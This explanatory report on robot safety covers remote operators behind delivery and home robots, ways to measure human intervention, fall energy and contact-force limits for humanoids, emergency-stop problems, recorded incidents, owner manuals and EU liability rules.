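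Operators also step in when the robot hasn't asked for help. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of 16 search-and-rescue missions, found that operators took over on difficult terrain, in narrow passages and dead ends, and sometimes just to save time. Steering one robot made it harder to keep track of the others, and one operator called it "not a good idea when you've got multiple robots running around".

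### How many robots one person can help

A robot that needs a remote operator is limited by network coverage, the hours when operators are on shift, and the number of robots each operator handles.

Under full teleoperation, each operator can cover only a few robots. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that queues for a remote driver almost disappeared with six drivers for every ten trucks. That is 40% fewer drivers than one per truck, but still fewer than two trucks per driver.

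Remote assistance lets one operator cover many more robots. Suppose a sidewalk robot drives for an average of 20 minutes between calls, and each call takes an operator an average of two minutes. If calls come at random and one operator covers eight robots, the average wait is about 2.2 minutes. If ten operators share 80 robots, the ratio is the same, but the average wait falls to about eight seconds because an operator is usually free when a robot calls. A small company in a new city may therefore respond more slowly than a large one with identical robots and the same staffing ratio.

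Operators can handle calls that arrive at random more easily than calls that arrive together. If a sudden storm made all 80 robots call for help at once, the ten operators would need eight rounds of two-minute calls, and the last robots would wait 14 minutes. Some robots would block kerb ramps while they waited. A company could prepare by keeping extra operators on call or by sending its robots back before the storm arrives.

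A lost connection also affects many robots at once. A teleoperated robot needs a timer that applies the brakes when commands stop arriving. If the timer allows 0.3 seconds, a robot travelling at 5 mph stops about 1.9 metres after losing contact. A robot that uses remote assistance can continue until it next needs an answer. Either could stop in a road, so it would make sense to check the connection before crossing and to keep robots out of places with known poor coverage. Serve Robotics lists errors caused by human supervisors and by network connectivity among the uncertainties it discloses to investors.

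Operators need training as well as a connection, but training doesn't make clean glass visible on a video feed. Coco's outright ban on driving through shelters is therefore safer than asking each operator to judge the gap.

### Kiwibot's operators in Colombia

Kiwi Campus, later called Kiwibot, used robots to deliver food around the University of California, Berkeley. Moss (2018), in *Kiwi Campus, a Colombian-Californian Startup, Is Rolling Out Autonomous Food Delivery*, described them as "advanced autonomous robots", but also reported that operators in Bogotá monitored them in real time and dealt with problems. According to The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery*, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia operated the robots for $2 an hour.

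Kiwi gave a more detailed account by the time it had made more than 60,000 deliveries. According to News Sniffer's *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don't Trap It*, employees in Medellín at first guided each robot's path entirely by remote control, and later set a series of waypoints that they could adjust during the trip. Kiwi had disclosed early on that it had operators, but if they were still steering every robot in September 2018, the word "monitor" badly understated their work.

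The change to waypoints moved Kiwi from teleoperation towards remote assistance. An operator who places a point 20 metres ahead can tolerate a delay of a second or two, provided the robot avoids obstacles on the way. Companies can hire operators wherever wages are low, because distance adds little delay. Medellín, in Colombia, is about 6,100 km from Berkeley, and a signal in optical fibre travels at roughly 200,000 km per second, so the round trip adds at least 0.06 seconds. A robot moving at 5 mph covers 14 cm in that time. Compressing the video and sending it over a mobile network can easily take longer.

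Kiwibot has since used the more accurate term "semi-autonomous" and said that its robots have remote and on-site support. The company is now called Robot.com, according to WFH.team's *Kiwibot remote jobs and company guide*, and announced ten new campuses under that name in 2026.

### NEO's Expert Mode

Remote operators of home robots can see much more of people's private lives than operators of sidewalk robots can. In October 2025, 1X began taking pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000, or $499 a month to rent. On its product page, 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy". The Robot Report lists opening doors, fetching items and switching off lights as tasks the robot should do from the first day. For chores it doesn't know, the owner can book a session with a remote operator through "Scheduled Expert Mode".

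1X's expert may in practice do all of the robot's work, although 1X's page says the expert will "remotely supervise" it, which sounds like remote assistance. In *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, Merritt (2025) reports that a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can take over the robot's body and cameras, and that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. DroneXL (2025) reports that loading three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher took five minutes and folding a sweater took two. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said openly that teleoperators would do much of the work at first.

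At two minutes a garment, a basket of 30 would take an hour. If a household rented NEO and booked an hour a day, the rental fee would cover less than $17 per hour of operator time, even if 1X spent the whole fee on operators. *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (Unpublished, 2025) says the operators are based in the United States, so 1X would probably have to ration their time or rely on them much less as the robot improved.

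1X has announced a new AI model that it says lets NEO generate its own actions in varied situations, so the 2025 test may understate the abilities of the robot customers will receive. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that production had started in California and that 1X planned its first private deliveries by the end of 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming" on 3 November.

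1X has promised that an operator can't take control without the owner's approval, and that coloured rings on the robot's head will change when an operator is active. It also says that the owner can mark rooms as no-go zones and that software can blur people so the operator doesn't see them. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich sees privacy as a sliding scale, with the robot working better the more data the owner shares.

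These limits are sensible, but each leaves a gap. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of a bedroom, but its camera could still see in through an open door. Blurring depends on software recognising a person, and it wouldn't hide a bank letter or a box of medicine. A guest may not know what the colour of the rings means, and the owner's approval doesn't cover the guest. According to The Jerusalem Post, Børnich has also acknowledged that a security breach is always possible, and an attacker wouldn't be limited to scheduled sessions.

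When pre-orders opened, 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covered matters such as website visits, orders and job applications, but nothing specific about video from the robot. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) didn't mention remote operators, and they treated all product specifications as a general illustration, with no warranty. Buyers must later accept separate terms of sale, which could fill these gaps. Until then, customers who had paid the $200 deposit had to rely mainly on advertising and interviews to learn what an operator could see.

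### Safety layer or hidden labour

The companies have good reasons to use remote operators. A person can often resolve a situation that is new to the software, and a robot that can request help doesn't have to act on an uncertain prediction. Each intervention also shows developers what the software couldn't handle.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes one way to train robots on remote operators' corrections. Remote users watched simulated robot arms and took over when necessary, and the system recorded which movements came from the person. The training method then weighted each part of the recording according to when the person had intervened, because long stretches of routine movement could otherwise outweigh a few seconds of useful correction.

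Such data is valuable but doesn't guarantee a capable robot. For *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) trained five navigation systems on the same 41 hours of remote driving in a simulated city. The best of them, CANVAS, delivered its cargo on time and in good condition in 70% of runs, compared with 43% and 46% for two conventional systems. The other four trained systems did so in 10% or less. Coco's "massive and growing" video collection could therefore be an advantage, but its size alone doesn't show how soon the company can do without pilots.

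Critics object to how companies present the human work. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), Cheon and Shin spent over 120 hours observing delivery robots and the people around them in two districts of Seoul. Workers in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots on foot, carrying phones and controllers. They drove the robots to their waiting places each morning, adjusted their speed and routes, and hid in nearby buildings during deliveries, coming out only if a customer had trouble. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". The service stopped at 5 p.m., when the operators finished work.

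These robots were in state-supported trials, so a commercial fleet may need fewer people. Having someone nearby is a reasonable precaution, and San Francisco requires it. The disguise is much harder to defend, because customers and officials who see a robot apparently working alone will overestimate what it can do.

Shop staff also had to carry orders outside, load the robots and confirm deliveries in a separate app, which kept beeping if they were slow. A human courier would have come in and picked up the food.

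Videos can also give the false impression that a robot is acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled autonomous, one was partly labelled, and five had no label either way. Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X. Without a label, viewers have to guess whether a person was controlling the robot. 1X's website makes a stronger claim, that NEO "works autonomously by default", which The NESS (2025) quotes and criticises. The claim could be literally true if NEO starts in autonomous mode, even if an operator then does most of the chores.

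BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that defenders of using remote operators in homes say people already let in cleaners and electricians. A commentary in The Robot Report suggests that 1X should openly sell NEO as a way for remote operators to do housework. That would remove the objection that the robot's abilities are overstated, but not the privacy objection, because the robot, with its cameras and microphones, stays in the home after a cleaner would have left.

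### What an intervention rate would have to count

How often people have to intervene would show how much a robot depends on them, but measured rates from commercial fleets are scarce. BTW Media calls Serve's remote-assistance rate the company's "hidden labor line".

Kim and colleagues measured how often simulated robots would need one kind of intervention, in which a person has to go and recover a robot that has tipped over or collided severely. Across seven navigation systems, this happened in 9% to 36% of runs. The system with the lowest rate barely moved, and ran out of time in 91% of its runs.

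Systems can also rank differently depending on whether recoveries are measured per run or per kilometre. One system, GNM, needed recovery in 16% of runs, and a conventional system using GPS needed it in 22%. But GNM averaged only 23 metres per run, compared with 86 metres for the conventional system. GNM therefore needed about 6.9 recoveries per kilometre, and the conventional system needed about 2.6.

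Another problem with counting remote interventions is that they vary so much in length. Suppose one robot needs a five-second approval every kilometre, and another needs ten minutes of steering every 10 kilometres. The first has ten times as many interventions but uses 5 seconds of operator time per kilometre, compared with 60 for the second.

A company that describes its delivery robots as autonomous should publish how many minutes of human work they need per kilometre and per completed delivery. It should give separate figures for approving a robot's actions, steering it and walking out to recover it, and include time spent watching without touching the controls. It should also state which streets, hours and weather the figures cover, since a company can lower its rate by avoiding difficult places. Collisions that happened without a call for help should be reported alongside the rate, because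 a robot that drives into a bus shelter unaided is not counted as needing an intervention.

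## Low mass, speed and force as a safety margin, and its loss in humanoids

Many of the failures described so far hurt nobody, often simply because the robot was light and slow. A humanoid has much less of this safety margin because it is heavy and tall and has to keep its balance.

Kinetic energy, ½*mv*², gives a first estimate of how hard a moving robot can hit. For a fall, the equivalent is *mgh*, where *g* is 9.8 m/s² and *h* is the distance the robot's centre of mass drops.

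| Robot | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg vacuum at 0.3 m/s | ½ × 4 × 0.3² | 0.18 J |
| 100 lb (45 kg) sidewalk robot at 5 mph | ½ × 45.4 × 2.235² | 113 J |
| 550 lb (250 kg) sidewalk robot at 12 mph | ½ × 249.5 × 5.364² | about 3,600 J |
| 60 kg humanoid falling over, *h* = 0.8 m | 60 × 9.8 × 0.8 | about 470 J |

The sidewalk robots in the table are at the legal limits in Los Angeles and Pennsylvania. The falling humanoid has about four times the energy of the Los Angeles robot and 2,600 times that of the vacuum. It would have to run at about 4 m/s to have as much kinetic energy as it has in the fall. Because it stores that energy just by standing up, a speed limit does little to reduce the danger from a fall.

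Sixty kilograms is a realistic weight for a humanoid. The average current humanoid weighs 66 kg and is 163 cm tall, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE.

A light robot can also lose this safety margin if it falls. A 4 kg vacuum that falls down a 2.5-metre flight of stairs gains 98 joules, more than 500 times its kinetic energy when driving on a flat floor, so its cliff sensor protects anyone at the bottom as well as the robot.

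### What kinetic energy leaves out

A robot's kinetic energy doesn't include the energy of its tools. In the earlier lawnmower example, the spinning blade had about 40 times as much energy as the moving mower.

It also doesn't account for the area of contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but the needle causes sharp pain and the ball little or none. The object a robot holds matters for the same reason. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a "wimpy" robot would still be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife.

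Clamping is a third omission. A gripper that closes slowly has almost no kinetic energy, but its motor can keep squeezing a trapped finger. A 66 kg humanoid that has fallen on someone and come to rest has no kinetic energy, but it could press down with up to 650 newtons. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person.

### Force and pressure limits for human contact

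Industrial robot standards address these omissions by limiting the force and pressure on each part of the body. The limits first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) moved most of that document into ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot installations. The limits are now in Annex M, which is informative (guidance rather than requirements). According to Zanella and colleagues, the values did not change.

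The table shows five of the body regions listed in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). A free impact is a brief knock after which the person can move away. For most of the body, the limits for a free impact are twice those for clamping.

| Body region | Clamping force | Free-impact force | Clamping pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
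| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² |

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a device against 100 adults at 29 places on the body until the pressure became painful. The limit for each place is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants began to feel pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications, and DGUV sets them below the level of even minor injury. The doubling for free impacts also comes from earlier literature. DGUV considers the values sufficiently conservative but says further research on the force limits is under way.

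To turn a force limit into a speed limit, Zanella and colleagues treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents soft tissue. The energy that goes into the tissue is

Δ*K* = ½ × *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) × *v*²

where *m*ᵣ is the effective mass of the robot, *m*ₕ is that of the body part and *v* is their relative speed. This must not exceed *F*²/(2*k*), where *F* is the force limit and *k* is the stiffness of the tissue.

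The free-impact limit for an adult's shin is 260 newtons. DGUV's test equipment uses a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per metre for the lower leg, so the leg may absorb at most 260²/(2 × 60,000), or 0.56 joules. The specification uses the whole body's mass, 75 kg, because a standing person can't easily pull a leg away. The 4 kg vacuum puts 0.17 joules into the leg, well within the limit. The Los Angeles sidewalk robot at 5 mph puts in about 71 joules, and would have to slow to 0.2 m/s to comply. A soft bumper would raise the permitted speed, but a delivery robot that had to meet the industrial limit might still be too slow to make deliveries.

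The limits don't legally apply to that robot. ISO (2016) restricts ISO/TS 15066 to industrial robot systems, although it says the principles can be useful elsewhere. ISO wrote ISO 10218 for robots used near working adults and excluded places open to the public. The limit values come from adults, and the list has no separate values for children.

### Crash tests with a child dummy

Crash tests give some idea of what happens to a child hit by a robot. For *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022), researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne drove a wheeled mobility device into two dummies. One represented a child of three to five, 1 metre tall and weighing 15 kg, and the other an average man. The device weighed 60 kg empty, about as much as some delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

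At 3.1 m/s, the lighter device had an estimated 32% chance of seriously injuring the child's chest and the heavier one 51%. A blow to the child's head from the heavier device had a 14% chance of causing serious injury. At 1.5 m/s and below, the tests showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest from the collision itself. The adult was more likely to suffer a broken shin, and that risk rose from 8% at 1 m/s to 33% at 3.1 m/s.

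More than doubling the device's mass hardly changed the peak force on the child's chest, which was about 1,260 newtons in both cases. The two-mass formula helps explain this. When a robot is much heavier than the body it hits, and the body is free to move, the energy the body absorbs depends largely on the body's own mass. The researchers' computer model similarly suggested that a robot's mass made little difference to head injuries above 20 kg, but that the risk was considerably lower for robots under 10 kg. Being light therefore makes a robot vacuum safer, but it helps a 30 kg humanoid much less than its weight suggests.

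Being knocked over is a separate danger. Half of the child dummy's 14 falls and one of the adult dummy's three would probably have caused a serious head injury. Slower collisions did not make the falls safer. The dummies couldn't put out a hand or recover their balance, so the tests don't measure how often a real person would fall.

The computer model also predicted that a blow to the head at only 0.15 m/s could give a small child a concussion. That is hard to reconcile with the crash tests, which produced a very low head-injury score at 1 m/s. The evidence for a limit of about 1.5 m/s near children is better, but it applies to wheeled machines that stay upright.

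### Why a balancing robot can't just switch off

If a safety system cuts the power to a wheeled delivery robot, its brakes hold it or it rolls to a stop, whether or not its software is working. But a two-legged robot stays up only because its controller constantly adjusts its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap". At Siemens, they built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid picked up and put down a one-inch cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stand still. The robot did the same if it lost the connection.

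Engineers can calculate the reliability of nearly all of this equipment. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the parts that detect an emergency and decide to stop would have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Two heavy-duty switches, whose failure rate engineers can also calculate, then cut the power. The humanoid has no such switches and relies on its balancing software for the last step. That software runs on an onboard computer with no safety rating, so nobody can assign the step a failure rate. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the complete system meets the standards.

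A humanoid may receive a stop command at a bad moment, such as when one foot is in the air. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of positions and movements from which a fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable posture. Since someone could press the emergency stop button at any time, the robot has to stay inside this envelope whenever it is working. This new kind of operating limit is demanding because a robot could be well below its speed limit and still be outside the envelope.

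Outside the envelope, trying to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes software that chooses between the two. In simulation, a G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movement. At that rate, a humanoid making ten emergency stops a day would fail about once every three days. Ordinary slow walking should be much easier to stop than the runs and sharp turns that cause the most trouble, so the real failure rate could be far lower. But 96.4% is well below the reliability engineers expect of an emergency stop.

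Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that the industry lacked even the basic capability of stopping a robot with a big red button.

A humanoid can also lose power when its battery runs flat, so it needs to sit or lie down while it still has enough charge to do so. Mounting the upper body on a wide wheeled base keeps the robot from falling, and some makers already use wheels, but the base has to stay upright without power, which rules out designs that balance on two wheels. Even on a stable base, the arms may sag or drop what they are holding when power is lost.

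### Arms, hot pans and stairs

A robot vacuum is about 10 cm high, so it rarely touches a person above the ankle unless they are lying down. A humanoid's hands can reach a person's face or a pan on the stove.

DGUV advises laying out industrial arm systems so that contact with the head can't occur, for instance by programming safe limits on where the arm can go. That works when the arm is bolted to a bench and adults stand in front of it, but a humanoid moves from room to room. A rule that kept its hands below 1.2 metres would protect the face of a standing adult, but the hands could still reach the face of the 1-metre-tall child in the crash tests.

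An arm's payload adds to its effective mass, which ISO/TS 15066 estimates as half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole payload. An arm with 6 kg of moving parts counts as 3 kg when empty and 8 kg when carrying a 5 kg pot. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy objects unsuitable for this kind of work near people, because their inertia normally makes the impact exceed the limits.

The force limits don't account for heat. ISO contrasts a small, harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. In a kitchen, a pan of hot water poses the same kind of hazard as the bolt. One litre gives up about 240,000 joules as it cools from 95 °C to body temperature, roughly 500 times the energy of the falling humanoid. If a gentle collision spilled the pan, the water could do far more harm than the impact.

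Stairs make a fall worse. A 60 kg humanoid falling down a 2.5-metre flight releases 1,470 joules more than it would falling on level ground. That energy would be spread over several impacts, but a person below has little room to step aside. Climbing also requires the robot to stand on one foot repeatedly, which is often the hardest position to stop from. An owner could keep the robot on one level, as people do with robot vacuums, but using stairs is one of the main reasons for giving a robot legs.

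### Recorded falls, kicks and blows

In mid-2026, a Unitree G1 was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, when a kindergarten-age boy leaned in close and the robot's spinning kick hit him in the stomach (Lim, 2026, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, The Asia Business Daily). He doubled over but was reportedly not seriously injured. In March, a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi Province had injured another child with its arm.

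Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons but doesn't explain how it was measured, and the figure seems low for a spinning kick. If it is right, the kick was within the industrial limit for an adult's abdomen, 220 newtons for a free impact. This would illustrate why adult limits are a poor guide for children.

Engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended" when it kicked the child, according to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. Performers program the moves in advance, and a robot that repeats a routine without checking for people will kick whatever is in the way. Roping off a few metres around the robot would probably have prevented the injury, much as fences protected people from early warehouse robots.

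*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids into twelve types. The largest groups were:

- falls onto a person (18 events);
- blows from an arm or the torso (15);
- movements caused by a perception error (13);
- crushing or pinching while handing something over (12);
- dropped objects or tools (11);
- contact with a swinging leg (10).

Falls are the largest group but make up only one event in seven. A humanoid that never fell could therefore still cause most of these kinds of accident. The counts don't include the robots' working hours, so we can't use them to estimate how likely any of these events is.

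### Lighter bodies, soft covers and controlled falls

Makers and researchers have tried to restore some of the lost safety margin. The simplest approach is to make the robot lighter. Halving its mass from 60 to 30 kg halves the energy of the fall to about 235 joules, which is still twice the energy of the Los Angeles delivery robot. If its full weight rested on someone's chest, it would press with 294 newtons, twice the clamping limit. A robot would have to weigh less than about 14 kg to stay within that limit.

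A tendon drive moves the joints with cables, so the designer can put heavy motors closer to the torso and make the arms lighter. When the person is much heavier than the arm, the permitted speed is roughly *F*/√(*km*ᵣ), where *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *m*ᵣ is the arm's effective mass. With the free-impact limit for the chest and DGUV's stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg could move at 0.9 m/s and one of 1 kg at 1.8 m/s. Carrying an object reduces this benefit because it adds to the arm's effective mass. Moving the motors to the torso also does little to make a fall less dangerous, because they still add to the robot's total mass.

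Soft covers spread the force over a larger area and a longer time. Prather and Keller found that nearly all humanoids, except those from 1X and Clone, had shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. In the crash-test researchers' model, rubber-like surfaces reduced the peak acceleration of a person's head by up to 82%.

But padding thin enough to wear can't absorb a whole fall gently. Stopping 470 joules with a steady force of 280 newtons, the free-impact limit for the chest, would take 470/280, or about 1.7 metres, of compression, which is more than the height of the average humanoid. A real fall may be less severe, since the robot pivots about its feet and the floor or its arms may take part of the blow. Even so, several centimetres of foam would leave the force far above the limit if the torso landed squarely on someone.

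*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports tests on a real PM01 humanoid, which was fitted with protective covers and made to fall by slipping, hitting an obstacle or losing power. The robot still worked after every trial, and pressure over most of the contact area was below 10 megapascals. The covers protected the robot well, but 10 megapascals (1,000 newtons per square centimetre) is about three to four times the free-impact pressure limit for an adult's chest. The pressure on a person could be lower because people are softer than floors, but measuring it would require a dummy under the robot.

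Researchers have also trained robots to fall better. *SafeFall* (2025) tested a controller in more than 5,000 simulated falls, at speeds of up to 4 m/s. In most, the robot pulled in its legs to lower its pelvis, and it could turn and put out an arm to shield its head and hands. Lowering the body first also helps bystanders, because the fall then releases less energy. If a 60 kg robot can lower its centre of mass by 30 cm under control, the remaining 50 cm drop releases 294 joules, compared with 470 for the full 80 cm.

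However, the controller is designed to limit damage to the robot, and an arm that swings out to protect the robot's head could hit a child nearby. A controller meant for homes would need to detect where people are and make the robot fall away from them. It would also have to keep working after the fault that caused the fall, which is impossible if the robot has lost all power.

### Standards for robots that balance

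ISO 13482, the service-robot standard now in force, dates from 2014. In it, ISO (2014) warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from impacts. According to ISO, the final draft of a second edition entered the approval stage in July 2025. That edition uses the conditions of physical contact between people and robots as a basis for its requirements.

ISO is also writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance. According to the proposal, the driverless-truck standard excludes these robots, the industrial-robot standards don't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication would be due in about mid-2028. By June 2026 the text was a committee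 draft, an early stage at which experts can still change much of it.

The draft covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. A second part will cover installing such robots at a particular site. The first part excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a factory humanoid that someone always steers remotely.

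It also excludes homes and other places open to the public, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for those settings. Another planned standard, ISO 25874, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots. Its draft scope recognises that people of any age or ability may use a service robot. It was still a working draft in April 2026.

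## Instruction manuals, warnings and foreseeable misuse

Manufacturers deal with many of the remaining dangers by giving the owner written instructions. *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*, the distributor Legit's safety instructions for humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree, forbids using the robots near children, pregnant women, elderly people or anyone with reduced mobility. This rule protects a child who walks up to the robot only if the owner has read it, remembers it and can keep the child away.

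### Safer design first, warnings last

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, puts the designer's options in a fixed order, which Keyence's *3-step Method* sets out:

1. Inherently safe design removes a hazard or makes it smaller. A mower designer might choose a lighter blade or set it further in from the edge.
2. Safeguarding adds guards and protective devices, such as the housing around the blade and the sensor that stops it when someone lifts the mower.
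3. Information for use covers the danger that is left, in manuals, labels and warning signals.

ISO (2003) explained this order in an earlier edition. Features built into the machine are likely to keep working, but even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow the information they are given. Robot vacuum owners have defeated safeguards by taping over cliff sensors, and have failed to follow instructions by leaving cables on the floor.

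Suppose an unprotected mower design would injure 1,000 people. Moving the blade inwards prevents 90% of those injuries, sensors prevent 95% of the rest, and a warning prevents half of what remains. Injuries fall to 100, then to 5, then to two or three. The warning alone would leave 500. The order of the measures doesn't change the total, so the main purpose of the ranking is to stop a manufacturer from choosing the cheapest and skipping the other two.

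The European Union's machinery regulation sets the same order. Manufacturers must tell users about "residual risks", those that remain because of shortcomings in the protective measures. A company that can fit a lift sensor can't rely on printing "do not lift" on the lid instead. If abnormal use would be dangerous, the design has to prevent it. If current technology doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet every requirement in full, the design must come as close as it can.

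### What three manuals ask of owners

The LawnMaster VBRM16 is a small mower with no boundary wire or charging dock. According to its manual, Lidl's *16cm MX 24V Lithium-Ion Cordless Robotic Lawnmower VBRM16*, it uses a camera to detect grass and ultrasonic sensors to detect obstacles more than 15 cm high. The table sorts some of the instructions for this mower, the Roborock vacuum described at the start, and Unitree's humanoids. The last column is a judgement based mainly on the sensors the manuals describe.

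| Kind | Instruction | Can the robot check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Vacuum: put a barrier around raised areas | Partly; it detects the drop but not the missing barrier |
| Place | Mower: give the lawn a paved edge 35 cm wide, or a barrier | Partly; it detects the change of surface when it gets there |
| Place | Humanoid: no stairs | Only if it can recognise stairs |
| Conditions | Vacuum: no standing water | Probably not |
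| Conditions | Mower: daylight or good artificial light | Yes, if it measures brightness with its camera |
| People | Vacuum: no infant or child asleep in the room | No |
| People | Mower: no people or pets in the cutting area | Partly; it can detect a tall object but not that it is a child |
| People | Humanoid: no users under 18 | No |
| Tasks | Mower: cut only lawn | Partly; foliage usually looks like grass to the camera |
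| Tasks | Humanoid: research, education, development, demonstration or entertainment | No |
| Preparation | Vacuum: pick up cords, nails and glass | Partly; small objects are the hardest to detect |
| Preparation | Mower: tell the neighbours about the risks | No |

Robots are best at checking physical conditions close to them. The Kärcher RLM 4 mower (manual on ManualsLib) detects steep slopes and can return to its dock when it rains, if the owner has activated the rain sensor. Kärcher also bars anyone under 16, and anyone who doesn't know the instructions, from using the mower, but its sensors can't check either requirement. An access code could stop some children from starting the mower, but a child could still walk in front of it while it is running.

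A few of LawnMaster's instructions are hard to reconcile with the purpose of owning a robot. If the lawn is open to the street or a neighbour's garden, the owner must fence it or be present whenever the mower is running. LawnMaster designed the mower to run for several hours once or twice a week, so the owner of an unfenced front garden could spend longer watching it than they would have spent mowing. Under the European Union's regulation, designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which the instruction to be present comes close to requiring.

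LawnMaster also lets owners switch off the ultrasonic sensors if the lawn is clear of obstacles or if long grass keeps triggering them. The mower then detects obstacles only by bumping into them. An owner who switches the sensors off while the garden is empty has followed the manual, but may forget to switch them on again before children come out to play.

Toro intends its large commercial mower for "professional, hired operators" and warns that operating it without training from an authorised distributor could lead to death or serious injury. This restriction is more realistic than Kärcher's, because an employer can choose who operates a machine and keep a record of their training. But the operator also has to keep children and other untrained bystanders away from a mower that weighs up to 71 kg and can cover 75,000 square metres, roughly ten football pitches.

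### A humanoid that nobody should use at home

Unitree does not sell its humanoids for housework, and their instructions show how far a current humanoid is from an ordinary household product. The *G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a reseller, states that the G1's walking mode does not support climbing stairs and that the robot should start from a lying or squatting position only on flat, hard ground. Users must learn how to make an emergency stop before they switch the robot on.

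Legit recommends staying at least 1 metre away and keeping the robot in sight. The average humanoid is 163 cm tall, so one that fell over without bending could hit someone standing well over a metre away. A metre also gives little protection from a robot walking towards someone.

The G1's instructions permit entertainment but forbid use near children. These terms conflict at a venue full of children, such as the amusement park in Xinjiang where a G1 kicked a boy. A manufacturer that names entertainment as an intended use can readily predict that children will come to watch. Performing near them is therefore a strong candidate for reasonably foreseeable misuse under the regulation's definition, even though the instructions forbid it.

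### Small lapses over many runs

Even a careful owner will sometimes miss a step. Suppose a vacuum's manual has ten instructions to follow before every run, and the owner follows each of them 99% of the time. If the lapses are independent, the chance of following all ten is

0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

so the owner misses at least one in about 10% of runs. A robot that runs daily would start about 35 times a year with something undone. Most of these lapses would do no harm, but a robot that runs more often gives its owner more chances to forget.

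Long manuals may make this worse. LawnMaster's list of safety instructions includes both keeping children out of the cutting area and not storing the battery near paper clips. Few owners will read every item on such a list as carefully as the most important ones require. The European Union requires instructions for non-professional users to suit the general education and acumen a manufacturer can reasonably expect of them, which supports putting the few warnings that could prevent a serious injury first.

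### European rules from December 2026

The European Union is changing its rules on compensation and on machine design within a few weeks of each other.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs compensation for damage from defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and robots placed on the market earlier stay under the previous rules. The original text said 9 December, which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed.

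Under the EU's product liability directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. According to the directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

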